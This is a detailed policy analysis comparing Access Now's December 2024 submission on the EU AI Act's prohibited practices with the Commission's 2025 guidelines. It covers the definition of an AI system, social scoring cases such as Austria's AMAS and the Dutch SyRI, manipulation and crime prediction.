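# Access Now's 2024 submission on the EU AI Act's prohibited practices, compared with the Commission's guidelines

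## The bans, the consultation and the two documents compared

In December 2024 the digital rights organisation Access Now asked the European Commission to interpret the bans in the EU's AI Act broadly and their exceptions narrowly, and to make public authorities prove that the systems they use fall outside the bans. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted some concepts, including the scope of the social scoring ban, about as broadly as Access Now wanted, but it kept exceptions that Access Now wanted removed or subject to strict safeguards.

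### What the Act forbids

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, identifies four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 bans practices at the unacceptable level. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements for qualities such as accuracy and reliability. Limited-risk systems are mostly subject to transparency duties, and the Act requires very little of minimal-risk systems.

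When Access Now answered, Article 5(1) contained eight bans:

- **(a)** Manipulation: subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
- **(b)** Exploitation: the same distortion and harm, achieved by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation.
- **(c)** Social scoring: rating people over time on their behaviour or characteristics, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context.
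- **(d)** Crime prediction: assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits.
- **(e)** Face scraping: building facial recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV.
- **(f)** Emotion recognition: inferring emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **(g)** Biometric categorisation: using data about a person's body or voice to infer their race, sex life, sexual orientation, political views, religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union.
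- **(h)** Real-time remote biometric identification (RBI): identifying people in public spaces, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, for law enforcement, with three exceptions.

Each ban applies only when a system meets all of its conditions. Ban (a) has four: someone must market, put into service or use an AI system; the system must deploy one of the listed techniques; the technique must distort behaviour or be intended to; and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely to result. A causal link must also run from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

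So the reading of a single word can decide a case. A camera that checks a lorry driver's face for signs of tiredness uses biometric data to infer the driver's state in a workplace. But if fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion, ban (f) does not apply, and the question of whether the safety exception covers the camera does not arise. In ban (d), the important word is "solely". A police force that gives its system one objective fact about a crime, alongside a great deal of profiling, can at least argue that the ban does not apply.

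This structure favours whoever wants to keep a system in use. An objector has to establish every element, while the provider (who develops the system) or the deployer (who uses it) needs only one to fail. This partly explains why Access Now spent so much of its answer on individual words and cared about the burden of proof. It complained that Swedish authorities had refused freedom of information requests about their welfare algorithms. An outsider who cannot find out how a score works cannot show that all the elements are present, even if a court reads each one generously.

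Most systems covered by an exception to a ban will still count as high-risk under the Act, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview of Article 5 that Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) bases on the guidelines. The choice is therefore often between banning a system and allowing it with conditions. For Access Now that is still a large difference, because it regards some of these systems as unacceptable however accurate they become.

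### The consultation

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, ran the consultation from 13 November to 11 December 2024. Companies, public authorities, academics, civil society groups and citizens could reply, though only in English. The Act had already fixed the legal concepts, so the AI Office used its consultation form, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), to request practical examples and points needing clarification.

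In the questionnaire, the AI Office set out the elements of each ban as it understood them before asking about it, often with a proposed reading. It wrote, for instance, that a smile is a "readily apparent" expression and not an emotion, and that predictions about places fall outside the ban on predicting crime. Respondents could therefore dispute specific readings, and Access Now did, at one point asking the Commission to delete a proposed definition.

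The consultation had 31 numbered questions, two on what an AI system is and the rest on the bans. For most bans, the AI Office asked which elements needed clarifying, which real systems met every element, and for which systems this was unclear. Where a ban had exceptions, it usually also asked which systems might fall under them. Access Now named many examples, including the Dutch welfare system SyRI, the Amsterdam Top400 list of supposed future offenders, the face search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes, and the EU's own travel authorisation system ETIAS.

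Each free-text answer was limited to 1,500 characters, or about 230 English words. Access Now's main answer on crime prediction breaks off mid-sentence, just as it reaches the burden of proof, presumably because it hit the limit. Elsewhere, Access Now appeals to the case law of the EU Court of Justice without naming a case. It supports some of its requests with a reason and a worked example, and states others without any argument. Given the limit, a missing argument does not prove that Access Now had none.

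Access Now describes itself as a global human rights organisation and has a registered office in Brussels. It combines technical support for people at risk with lobbying, legal work and grants, and runs RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Its Brussels team works on AI, data protection, freedom of expression and the use of digital systems in migration. The submission reflects this work on migration, discussing visa scoring and asylum interviews under several bans. Access Now filed it on the afternoon of the last day of the consultation.

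By then the Commission had already done some of the drafting. According to a Lexis+ summary of reporting by the news service MLex, a subgroup of the European AI Board, which represents the member states, met on 29 November to discuss the bans. On 10 December, the day before the consultation closed, the Commission briefed the Board's senior representatives on examples it was considering for the guidelines. It published the guidelines 55 days after Access Now filed. The Commission may still have read the replies, but this timeline makes it hard to credit any one of them with a particular sentence in the guidelines.

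Access Now was also in a minority. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies under contract to the Commission. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) gives these shares:

| Respondents | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers | 47.2% |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% |
| Academia | 10.7% |
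| Public authorities | 8.09% |
| Citizens | 5.74% |

Another 13.3% described themselves as "others". The country figures imply roughly 380 respondents, including about 54 from civil society and about 22 citizens. CEPS calls the sample skewed and warns that it may not represent the people most affected by AI systems. It lists Access Now among the respondents, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Microsoft and the French Banking Federation.

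These percentages measure participation, not influence. About 18% of respondents also answered on behalf of other organisations, so one reply may represent dozens of members. A single well-chosen example can also help a drafter more than thirty letters asking for clarity. Still, the Commission received more than three replies from the industry side, which would have to comply with the bans, for each one from civil society groups like Access Now.

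### What weight the guidelines carry

The Act requires the Commission to write these guidelines. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, and followed them on 6 February with separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system. Neither set of guidelines is binding. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), states that authoritative interpretation is reserved for the Court of Justice of the European Union.

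The guidelines matter more in practice than "non-binding" suggests. The law firm Paul, Weiss told clients in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that it expects them to persuade authorities and courts. That seems right, because a national regulator with a new law and no judgments to go on will turn first to the Commission's reading. The Bundesnetzagentur has already based its public explanation of Article 5 on it. But the Court can disagree with the Commission, so a claimant can still put to a judge an Access Now argument that the Commission rejected, and a company can contest one that it accepted.

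The February 2025 text was formally still a draft, and its covering document is titled accordingly, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), from the Italian law project BioDiritto, dates the enactment to July 2025, and the Bundesnetzagentur gives 29 July 2025 as the date from which the text was available in all official EU languages. Anyone relying on exact wording in a legal dispute should check it in the July version. The comparison with Access Now's requests uses the February text, C(2025) 884.

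### Changes to Article 5 since then

On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law mainly makes the AI Act simpler to comply with, but it also adds two prohibitions to Article 5. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence, as it may for police investigations.

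The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The legislators did not reword any of the original eight bans, so every disagreement between Access Now's submission and the guidelines still concerns current law.

Neither of the two new bans requires proof of significant harm, as bans (a) and (b) do. Access Now feared that this requirement would turn the ban on manipulation into an "empty shell". The European Parliament and Council also wrote the limits of the new bans into the article itself. A provider breaks them if the forbidden output is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks them if that output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable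 and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The legislators left more of the limits of the original eight bans to the guidelines, which gave Access Now good reason to respond to the 2024 consultation.

The 2025 guidelines do not cover the additions, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out in its own guidance. The Commission has published separate draft guidelines on the additions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Its press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, describes the new draft as a complement to the existing guidelines, not a replacement. As of early December 2026, Article 5(1) contains ten bans, and the 2025 guidelines remain the Commission's interpretation of the first eight.

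Breaches of the original bans have been punishable since 2 August 2025. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. People can complain to the competent authorities.

### How the comparison works

For each disputed concept, this section compares the AI Office's draft position in the questionnaire, Access Now's request, and the guidelines. The draft is included as a baseline, to avoid crediting Access Now with something the AI Office had already proposed. For example, the draft already extended the social scoring ban to private companies, so nobody had to persuade the AI Office of that in December.

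The labelling of biometric datasets is a simple example of the procedure. Ban (g) does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data. In the questionnaire, the European AI Office described this exclusion as "including in the field of law enforcement", which leaves it open to everyone else. Access Now objected that the Act grants the exception to law enforcement only. The guidelines keep the wider version, so the objection is classed as "rejected".

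The other possible outcomes are "adopted", "partly adopted" and "not addressed". All four describe the wording of the guidelines, not what caused it. When a request counts as adopted, the Commission may have taken the idea from Access Now, another respondent, a member state or its own lawyers.

The full texts are worth checking here because even official summaries can contain mistakes. The Bundesnetzagentur's list of conditions for ban (b) repeats the conditions for ban (a) word for word and omits the exploitation of a vulnerability, which is what ban (b) is meant to prohibit.

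## What counts as an AI system, and how broadly to read the bans

Article 5 bans only practices that involve an AI system. A welfare office that scores claimants with software outside the Act's definition of an AI system cannot breach the social scoring ban, even if the score seriously harms people. Access Now therefore opened its submission by arguing for a broad definition and closed it by asking the Commission to read the bans broadly.

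### The definition

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. The July 2025 version of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) splits that sentence into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
2. It works with some degree of autonomy, meaning independence from human involvement.
3. It may adapt after deployment, by learning while in use.
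4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The word "may" makes adaptation optional, and most of the other elements are easy to meet. An ordinary spreadsheet, for example, runs on a machine, serves a purpose and can produce a forecast that somebody acts on. Inference is therefore what separates AI from other software. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

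In its questionnaire, the European AI Office described inference as covering two stages, deriving models or algorithms from data before deployment and producing outputs in use. A spam filter, for example, derives a pattern during training from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, then applies that pattern to new emails.

### Access Now's four requests

Access Now asked the Commission not to define autonomy any further. It argued that systems can be autonomous in some respects and not in others, and that the degree of autonomy reveals little about the effect on human rights, so any threshold would be arbitrary. The Commission did write several paragraphs on autonomy, but its definition requires very little autonomy. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself, and only fully manual systems are excluded. This request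 counts as partly adopted, and Access Now lost little from the Commission's decision to define autonomy further.

Access Now also wanted inference to include the logical rules of expert systems, which are programs that apply knowledge encoded by human specialists. The Commission adopted this, and Recital 12 supports it well by mentioning "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" alongside machine learning. The Commission's example is early software for medical diagnosis. Confusingly, it later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

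In its other two, more ambitious requests, Access Now asked the Commission to give more weight to the elements about outputs and influence than to the technical ones, and to presume that all algorithmic and predictive systems fall within the Act. The Commission rejected both. It treats inference as indispensable, lists several kinds of excluded software, and rules out automatic determinations that a system is or is not covered.

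Almost any software used to make decisions about people has effects, so giving effects more weight could bring nearly all of it under the Act. The Commission itself points out that programs have produced predictions for decades. Access Now would presumably have accepted such broad coverage, but the legislators had already excluded some software in Recital 12, and non-binding guidelines cannot undo that. It would have been easier to defend a rebuttable presumption, which would let a deployer escape the Act by showing that people had written all the software's rules. Access Now did not specify whether it meant this or something stronger.

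### The loophole argument

Access Now's main reason for the presumption was that developers could otherwise evade the Act. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers can convert a neural network into a functionally equivalent decision tree or set of rules. Access Now cites TREPAN for this.
2. The converted system carries the same risks, because the harm comes from what a system does and not from how it works inside.
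3. If the Act excludes rule-based systems, a developer can convert a network and avoid regulation.

TREPAN does not quite support the first premise, because it only approximates the network. The computer scientists Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed it in the mid-1990s to make trained networks easier to understand. The algorithm feeds the network examples, some of them artificial, records its answers, and grows a decision tree that reproduces those answers as well as it can. Craven and Shavlik measured success by "fidelity", the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. Some common types of network can in principle be converted exactly, but the tree can become unmanageably large.

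But this hardly weakens the argument. If a decision tree agrees with a fraud-scoring network in 95 of every 100 cases, it will flag mostly the same people for investigation, and a claimant who loses benefits will not care that the two disagree in the other five cases.

The argument fails at its third premise, because no natural person defines the rules in a TREPAN tree. An algorithm extracts them from a network that another algorithm trained on data. The AI Office describes deriving a model from data before deployment as inference. The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines, and adds that an element of the definition need not be present in both the building and use phases. An extracted tree therefore remains an AI system even if it never changes again, so converting a network into one gives the developer no legal advantage.

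It might still help in practice, because a regulator who receives only a finished list of rules may not be able to tell whether an official or an algorithm wrote it. To find out, the regulator would need access to records of how the system was built, which again raises Access Now's concern about who has to prove what.

Access Now did not mention a better version of the loophole, which needs no neural network and no disguise. An analyst could use statistical software to find out which characteristics were common among past benefit fraudsters, then write ten rules by hand. The Commission excludes software intended solely for descriptive analysis or hypothesis testing, as well as software that follows fixed rules programmed by people. Neither step would involve an AI system, yet the ten rules might flag many of the same people as a trained model. The definition guidelines seem to leave this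 route open.

### Regression and other simple methods

Many respondents wanted the definition narrower. CEPS, in its analysis of the replies, found that the exclusion of logistic regression and fixed rules was a common request. Logistic regression estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a loan default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the person, such as income, and each b is a weight. People usually choose the facts, and the software estimates the weights from past cases.

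Regression takes its weights from data, which is what Recital 12 describes as machine learning, and a large weight on someone's postcode can do the same damage in a regression as in a neural network. The arguments for leaving regression out are that statisticians have used it for generations, its weights are open to inspection, and companies should not face a new body of law for routine calculations. But including it would often add no requirements, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face none under the Act. The added duties would fall on uses like credit scoring, where regression is common, the Act imposes high-risk duties, and people have most to lose.

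The Commission's guidelines are unclear about which systems count as AI. The Commission excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", because they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as one indication of this. A bank could read this as exempting every regression model, but the Commission also lists fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as AI systems, and these can be built with logistic regression.

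The narrower reading looks better because the Commission's examples in the passage are faster physics simulations and satellite bandwidth allocation, where machine learning reduces computation and nobody is scored. The European Commission (2025) had already used the same wording in February and did not clarify it after five months of questions about regression.

The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves using a preset scoring formula, and simple prediction systems. The exclusion for simple prediction systems should worry Access Now more. It covers any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission had in mind uses like forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But a benefits agency that investigates everyone in a district with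 an above-average fraud rate is also making a crude prediction from an average. Under the Commission's wording, that crudeness is a reason to leave the agency's system outside the Act.

### SyRI

Access Now's own example of a harmful simple system was SyRI, which Dutch authorities used to link records from different government bodies and flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. It meets most of the definition without difficulty. It ran on computers, produced risk reports without a person working out each result, and influenced whom officials investigated. Whether it inferred anything depends on how it worked:

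- If developers trained its risk model on past fraud cases, it was an AI system.
- If officials wrote the risk indicators and the software merely checked files against them, it was basic data processing and falls outside.
- If the software reasoned from encoded expert knowledge, it was an expert system and falls inside.

The boundary between knowledge-based AI and ordinary databases is thin. The Commission lists sorting among the operations of both, along with matching for knowledge-based AI and filtering for databases.

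The Dutch state denied that SyRI used deep learning, but it did not disclose the risk model, so the District Court of The Hague could not check. In February 2020 the court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The case supports Access Now's claim that a system need not be sophisticated to violate people's rights. It also shows that a court can stop such a system without deciding whether it is AI. The AI Act could add a ban that applies before a system is used on anyone, but whether the ban would cover SyRI would depend on technical facts that the state kept secret.

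### Should the bans be read broadly?

Once a system counts as AI, the next dispute is how to read a ban whose wording is unclear. Access Now told the European AI Office that the Commission should read the bans broadly because they exist to prevent severe harm to fundamental rights. It wanted international human rights law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to be the central guide to which risks are unacceptable.

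Paragraph 51 of the February version of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) requires the bans to be interpreted in the light of the Charter, the EU Treaties and international conventions to which the EU is a party. The Commission also acknowledges the Act's "preventative and safety logic", but concludes in paragraph 57 that the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly". Access Now's request for a broad reading counts as rejected, and its request about the Charter as partly adopted.

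One of the Commission's two reasons for reading the bans narrowly is that violations of them "interfere the most with the freedoms of others". This is an odd reason, because serious damage to other people's freedom would seem to favour broad protection. The Commission may have meant that the bans themselves restrict the freedom of providers and deployers most, which would support a narrow reading, but it wrote "violations".

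The other reason is the size of the fines. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 7% of turnover instead of €35 million, so a company with €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. Behind this reason is the serious principle that people should be able to tell from a law what it punishes, which the Charter protects in criminal matters. An authority should not extend a ban to a practice that its wording does not cover.

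Still, that doesn't mean every doubt should favour the company. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, and data protection law up to 4%, yet the Court of Justice has interpreted central concepts in both fields broadly. An authority can also consider uncertainty when setting the fine, without deciding that the practice is legal.

The argument from fines is weakest for the deployers that Access Now worries about most. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined, and EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million. A police force in a country that does not fine public bodies would still benefit from a reading that the Commission justifies by the highest fines.

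Access Now's argument also has a gap, because a preventive purpose can help to choose between two plausible meanings of a word but cannot show how far the legislators meant to go. They also wanted the Act to promote innovation, and they deliberately put conditions such as "significant harm" into the bans. A reading so broad that those conditions had no effect would be as hard to defend as one so narrow that it made the bans useless.

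### Narrow bans and narrow exceptions

Access Now wanted broad bans with narrow exceptions, both of which would make more practices illegal. Paragraph 57 complicates this, because narrow bans make fewer practices illegal while narrow exceptions make more illegal. For example, an employer might use cameras to detect anger among warehouse staff and argue that this prevents fights. A narrow reading of the ban would favour the employer if there were any doubt about whether the system infers an emotion, but a narrow reading of the safety exception would count against the employer if there were any doubt about whether preventing fights is a safety reason. According to BioDiritto's summary of the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission does read this exception narrowly.

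The two rules can coexist if it is clear which words set out the ban and which set out an exception, but sometimes it isn't. For example, the ban on crime prediction leaves out systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts. In the questionnaire, the AI Office called these systems "excluded" in one place and an "exception" in another. If the wording that leaves them out is part of the ban's definition, paragraph 57 supports leaving out more systems, but if it is an exception, the usual strict reading of exceptions would leave out fewer.

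All this concerns the February text. BioDiritto's summary of the July version does not mention a general rule of narrow interpretation, but a short summary could easily omit it, so it is unclear whether paragraph 57 survived. There is also little enforcement practice to go on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

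Access Now also asked the Commission to make clear that a use of real-time facial recognition is not lawful merely because the Act does not ban it. The Commission did so for all AI systems. Paragraph 43 of the guidelines states that a practice outside Article 5 may still breach other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination, and paragraph 50 adds that nobody may use an exception to justify breaking other EU law. This softens the effect of a narrow reading of the bans, but a claimant who relies on another law may have to wait until the system is in use, and must then prove a different kind of breach.

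### Access Now's later submission

Access Now returned to the bans in July 2025, in its reply to a consultation on high-risk systems. The biometrics questions covered only systems that Article 5 does not prohibit and the line between prohibited and high-risk systems, not the guidelines as a whole. Access Now's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) nevertheless repeats that a permitted use can violate the Charter. Its example is police software that searches for a suspect in lawfully obtained CCTV stills after a serious crime. Access Now argues that this would still be unlawful if the software worked less well for people of colour or if police used it disproportionately against them.

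Access Now also warned that governments might get around the ban on real-time identification by giving a system features of after-the-fact analysis while running it in nearly real time. It wanted the ban to cover any such system that worked in effect like a real-time one. This repeats the TREPAN argument, but the argument is stronger here because the Act defines "real-time" by the absence of significant delay. A system that identifies people within seconds meets that condition whatever its developer calls it.

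## Manipulation, social scoring and crime prediction

The Commission's guidelines include most of what Access Now wanted on two of the first four bans, those on exploitation and social scoring. They include less of what it wanted on crime prediction, where they leave police and courts considerable room to use risk scores.

### Manipulation and exploitation

The bans on manipulation (a) and on exploiting vulnerabilities (b) both require distorted behaviour and significant harm. Only ban (a) also requires that the technique impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission assumes that the vulnerabilities covered by ban (b) already limit that ability.

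Access Now suggested a tool for weighing a harm's severity and likelihood, to make the harm test clearer. In its questionnaire, the European AI Office had said that effects on health or finances must be "sufficiently important" and left the rest to be decided case by case. In its guidelines, the European Commission added considerations: severity, context and cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and whether the harm lasts. Under the guidelines, a bruise will usually be too minor, while a chatbot that encourages self-harm meets the threshold. But the Commission did not explain how to weigh these considerations against each other, so the request counts as partly adopted.

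The Commission also made how likely harm is depend partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took steps to prevent it. A careful company can therefore argue that it did not breach the ban even when somebody gets hurt. But the Commission does not require bad intent, so a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data can breach ban (a) even if nobody designed it to manipulate.

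Access Now asked whether a "specific social or economic situation" means an individual's circumstances or the status of a group such as immigrants or refugees. In its guidelines, the Commission included legal status and membership of a vulnerable group, and named migrants and refugees as examples, so the request counts as adopted. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can also qualify, but loneliness cannot, because anyone may be lonely.

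Of the systems that Access Now named, TikTok's recommendation algorithm best fits the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Access Now cited 2022 reports that the algorithm could infer depression or anxiety from people's use of the app, and sometimes suggested content that made them worse. Teenage users are vulnerable because of their age, and the Commission lists depression, eating disorders and self-harm among the harms that addictive services can cause young people. Adults would have to show that they were vulnerable because of a disability, which the Commission limits to long-term impairments, so a short period of depression might not count. The case is weakest on distortion, because a complainant would have to show that the recommendations changed what the user did and did not merely match an existing interest in gloomy videos.

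Access Now's other examples have larger gaps:

- Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target American voters. The main harm would be to democracy, but the Commission counts harm to society only alongside significant effects on individuals.
- Users provoked Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, into posting racist messages. They manipulated the system, and Access Now does not identify a vulnerability that Tay exploited.
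- Access Now links the design of the trading app Robinhood to a young investor's suicide. The harm could hardly be worse, but an app can send notifications without AI, and the Commission's age category covers children under 18 and older people, not young adults.

### Social scoring

Access Now asked for a broad reading of almost every condition in ban (c), from the period the data cover to the treatment that follows from the score.

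| Access Now's request | The Commission's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duration should not matter | The data must cover a period of time, but authorities should prevent evasion | Partly adopted |
| "Social behaviour" should be a broad term | It includes habits, volunteering, paying debts and dealings with the police | Adopted |
| Proxies such as postcodes should count, including non-personal data | An address is a personal characteristic; no answer on non-personal data | Partly adopted |
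| The ban should cover welfare, employment and migration | It covers every sector, public and private | Adopted |
| The ban should stop authorities from merging databases excessively | Data must have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score | Partly adopted |
| Deployers should have to prove that their systems are lawful | Providers and deployers must do so when a regulator checks | Partly adopted |

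The guidelines' answer on the burden of proof may be the most useful to Access Now. When a regulator investigates, the company or authority must explain how its system works, disclose the types and sources of data, and show that any bad treatment is justified. This would help with the Swedish welfare algorithms, which Access Now says the authorities refused to release information about. But it doesn't help a journalist who requests documents or a claimant who goes straight to court. A court could also hold that a regulator seeking a large fine must itself prove the breach, despite the guidelines.

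### The Austrian employment algorithm

Access Now's most detailed example of social scoring was a system at AMS, Austria's public employment service. AMS wanted to use it to sort job seekers into people who need no help, people who might benefit from retraining, and people with poor prospects, who would receive less help from AMS itself.

Access Now wrote that AMS had "deployed" the algorithm and that it had led to detrimental outcomes. This seems overstated. According to a 2023 judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, AMS had been developing the system, known as AMAS, since 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020. Access Now's claim about the scores is better supported. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no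 problem*, reported that women and disabled people received lower scores.

The dispute over the authority's decision lasted five years. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court overturned the decision, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside and called for a new review, and the lower court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already had to delete its data by then and that the project is over. The case was about data protection law and did not decide whether AMAS was social scoring, so it does not settle what would happen if an employment service introduced the same system today.

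AMAS would probably count as an AI system. It estimated people's chances of finding work with a statistical model, which its designers published as a logistic regression. The definition guidelines are unclear about whether they exclude that method, but on the narrower reading of the exclusion, the Act covers a model that learns from past cases and scores people.

It also classified people by personal characteristics, including age, sex, disability and citizenship. The Commission accepts a label as a score, so sorting people into three groups is enough. The time condition is less certain, but AMAS should meet it because it drew on employment history, which covers years. If AMS had used only facts such as age and citizenship, it could have called the result a one-off rating, and Access Now wanted to close this gap.

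The score must also play a "sufficiently important role" in how AMS treats people. Austrian judges seem to have disagreed about this. According to a summary by IOE, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof considered the algorithm decisive in counselling. The 2025 court found that advisers kept meaningful authority and could override the algorithm, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. But that court applied a rule against solely automated decisions. Ban (c) also covers scores that officials combine with their own judgement, so AMS could win its data protection case and still meet this condition.

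Unfavourable treatment is easier to establish, because the Commission requires no actual damage. It mentions employment programmes as a case in which preference for some people means worse treatment for others. But the treatment must also occur in an unrelated context, or be unjustified or disproportionate, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes in its summary of the guidelines.

On context, the Commission gives a very similar example: a labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who receives state support. It accepts age and education as relevant data, but not marital status, chronic illness or addiction. It also cites a Polish profiling system that the authorities abandoned after it was held unconstitutional. By this standard, the Austrian use of disability data is doubtful, though AMS could reply that an employment service needs health information to find suitable work. Access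 Now also objected to lower scores for people over 30, but the Commission's example favours AMS on this point because it accepts age as relevant.

The case that the treatment was unjustified is stronger. Women with children lost points under one version of the model, while men with children did not, according to Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*. If mothers struggle to find work because employers discriminate against them, offering them less training makes their position worse. This holds even if, as AMS could argue, the model reflects the labour market accurately and limited training money should go where it helps most. Being a woman is also not a form of behaviour, so reduced support cannot be a proportionate response to it.

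AMS could also invoke the Commission's protection for lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, but that protection applies only if the evaluation complies with other EU law. Digital Watch quotes a Cambridge specialist who thought the procedure was likely to break the directive on equal treatment of men and women at work. If she is right, ban (c) would probably cover AMAS. The case would be much closer if the system did not treat mothers and fathers differently.

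### Welfare and visas

In its welfare examples, the Commission again separates relevant from irrelevant data. To estimate the risk of benefit fraud, an agency may use lawfully collected data that bear on entitlement to the benefit, but not the nationality of a claimant's spouse or behaviour on social media. The Commission also says that a system profiling parents for childcare benefit fraud by low income and dual nationality is prohibited, and compares it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Access Now had cited that scandal because postcodes served as a proxy for poverty and migrant background.

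Access Now says that Danish fraud algorithms treated "unusual" living arrangements as a main sign of fraud, which harmed migrant families and disabled people in particular. This case is harder because many benefits depend on who lives in a household, so the authority can say that the data are relevant. An objector would have to argue that treating an uncommon household as suspicious is unjustified. That seems a good argument, but none of the Commission's examples settles the question.

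Access Now says that Swedish officials automatically investigated people whom the algorithm flagged as high risk. This meets the ban's condition of unfavourable treatment, because the Commission's guidelines count extra inspections for suspected fraud even when they cause no loss. Whether the ban applies also depends on what data went into the score and how the authority justified using them.

In its examples on migration, the Commission says ban (c) may cover a system that monitors people in a refugee camp over time to predict who will abscond. But it also says authorities may use data on behaviour in camps for resettlement decisions, if they follow EU migration law and the treatment is proportionate.

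Access Now's main visa example was a discontinued British tool that sorted applicants into green, yellow and red streams, partly by nationality. A red rating greatly reduced the chance of getting a visa. The UK is outside the EU, but a member state could build a similar tool. Access Now says the Dutch foreign ministry used a scoring system that led to ethnic profiling.

Such a tool would meet several elements of ban (c), since nationality is a personal characteristic and a refusal is unfavourable treatment. But immigration records used for immigration decisions do not come from an unrelated context, so the objection would have to be that the treatment is unjustified because applicants suffer for what their compatriots did. If officials wrote the list of nationalities they considered risky themselves, the tool might not be an AI system.

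### Crime prediction

The disputes over ban (d) concern the word "solely" and the exception for systems that support a human assessment. The exception applies only if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

Access Now asked whether "solely" in the ban on crime prediction refers only to profiling or also to personality traits. The Commission answered that it applies to both, and that any other element in the assessment must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. Police therefore cannot avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile.

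Access Now wanted "support" to be defined narrowly and the ban to cover any system whose output plays a "determining role". The Commission requires trained people who can question the output and stop using the system, and it warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. But it did not adopt the "determining role" test, so the request counts as partly adopted.

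In one of the Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial may consult a tool trained on data about similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. The Commission places this outside the ban because the judge must find valid legal grounds for detention. The exception apparently depends on what the judge already knows, even if the score is based heavily on the suspect's social position. This leaves a gap, because a judge with weak evidence could easily base the decision on a high score.

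Access Now also asked the Commission to say that mere suspicion is not an objective and verifiable fact. The Commission instead described reasonable suspicion as a typical case for the exception, because it will "normally" rest on facts. In its example, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery and can verify that they discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. On this reading, a hunch would not be enough, but the Commission did not expressly exclude uncorroborated police intelligence, which was Access Now's concern. This request also counts as partly adopted.

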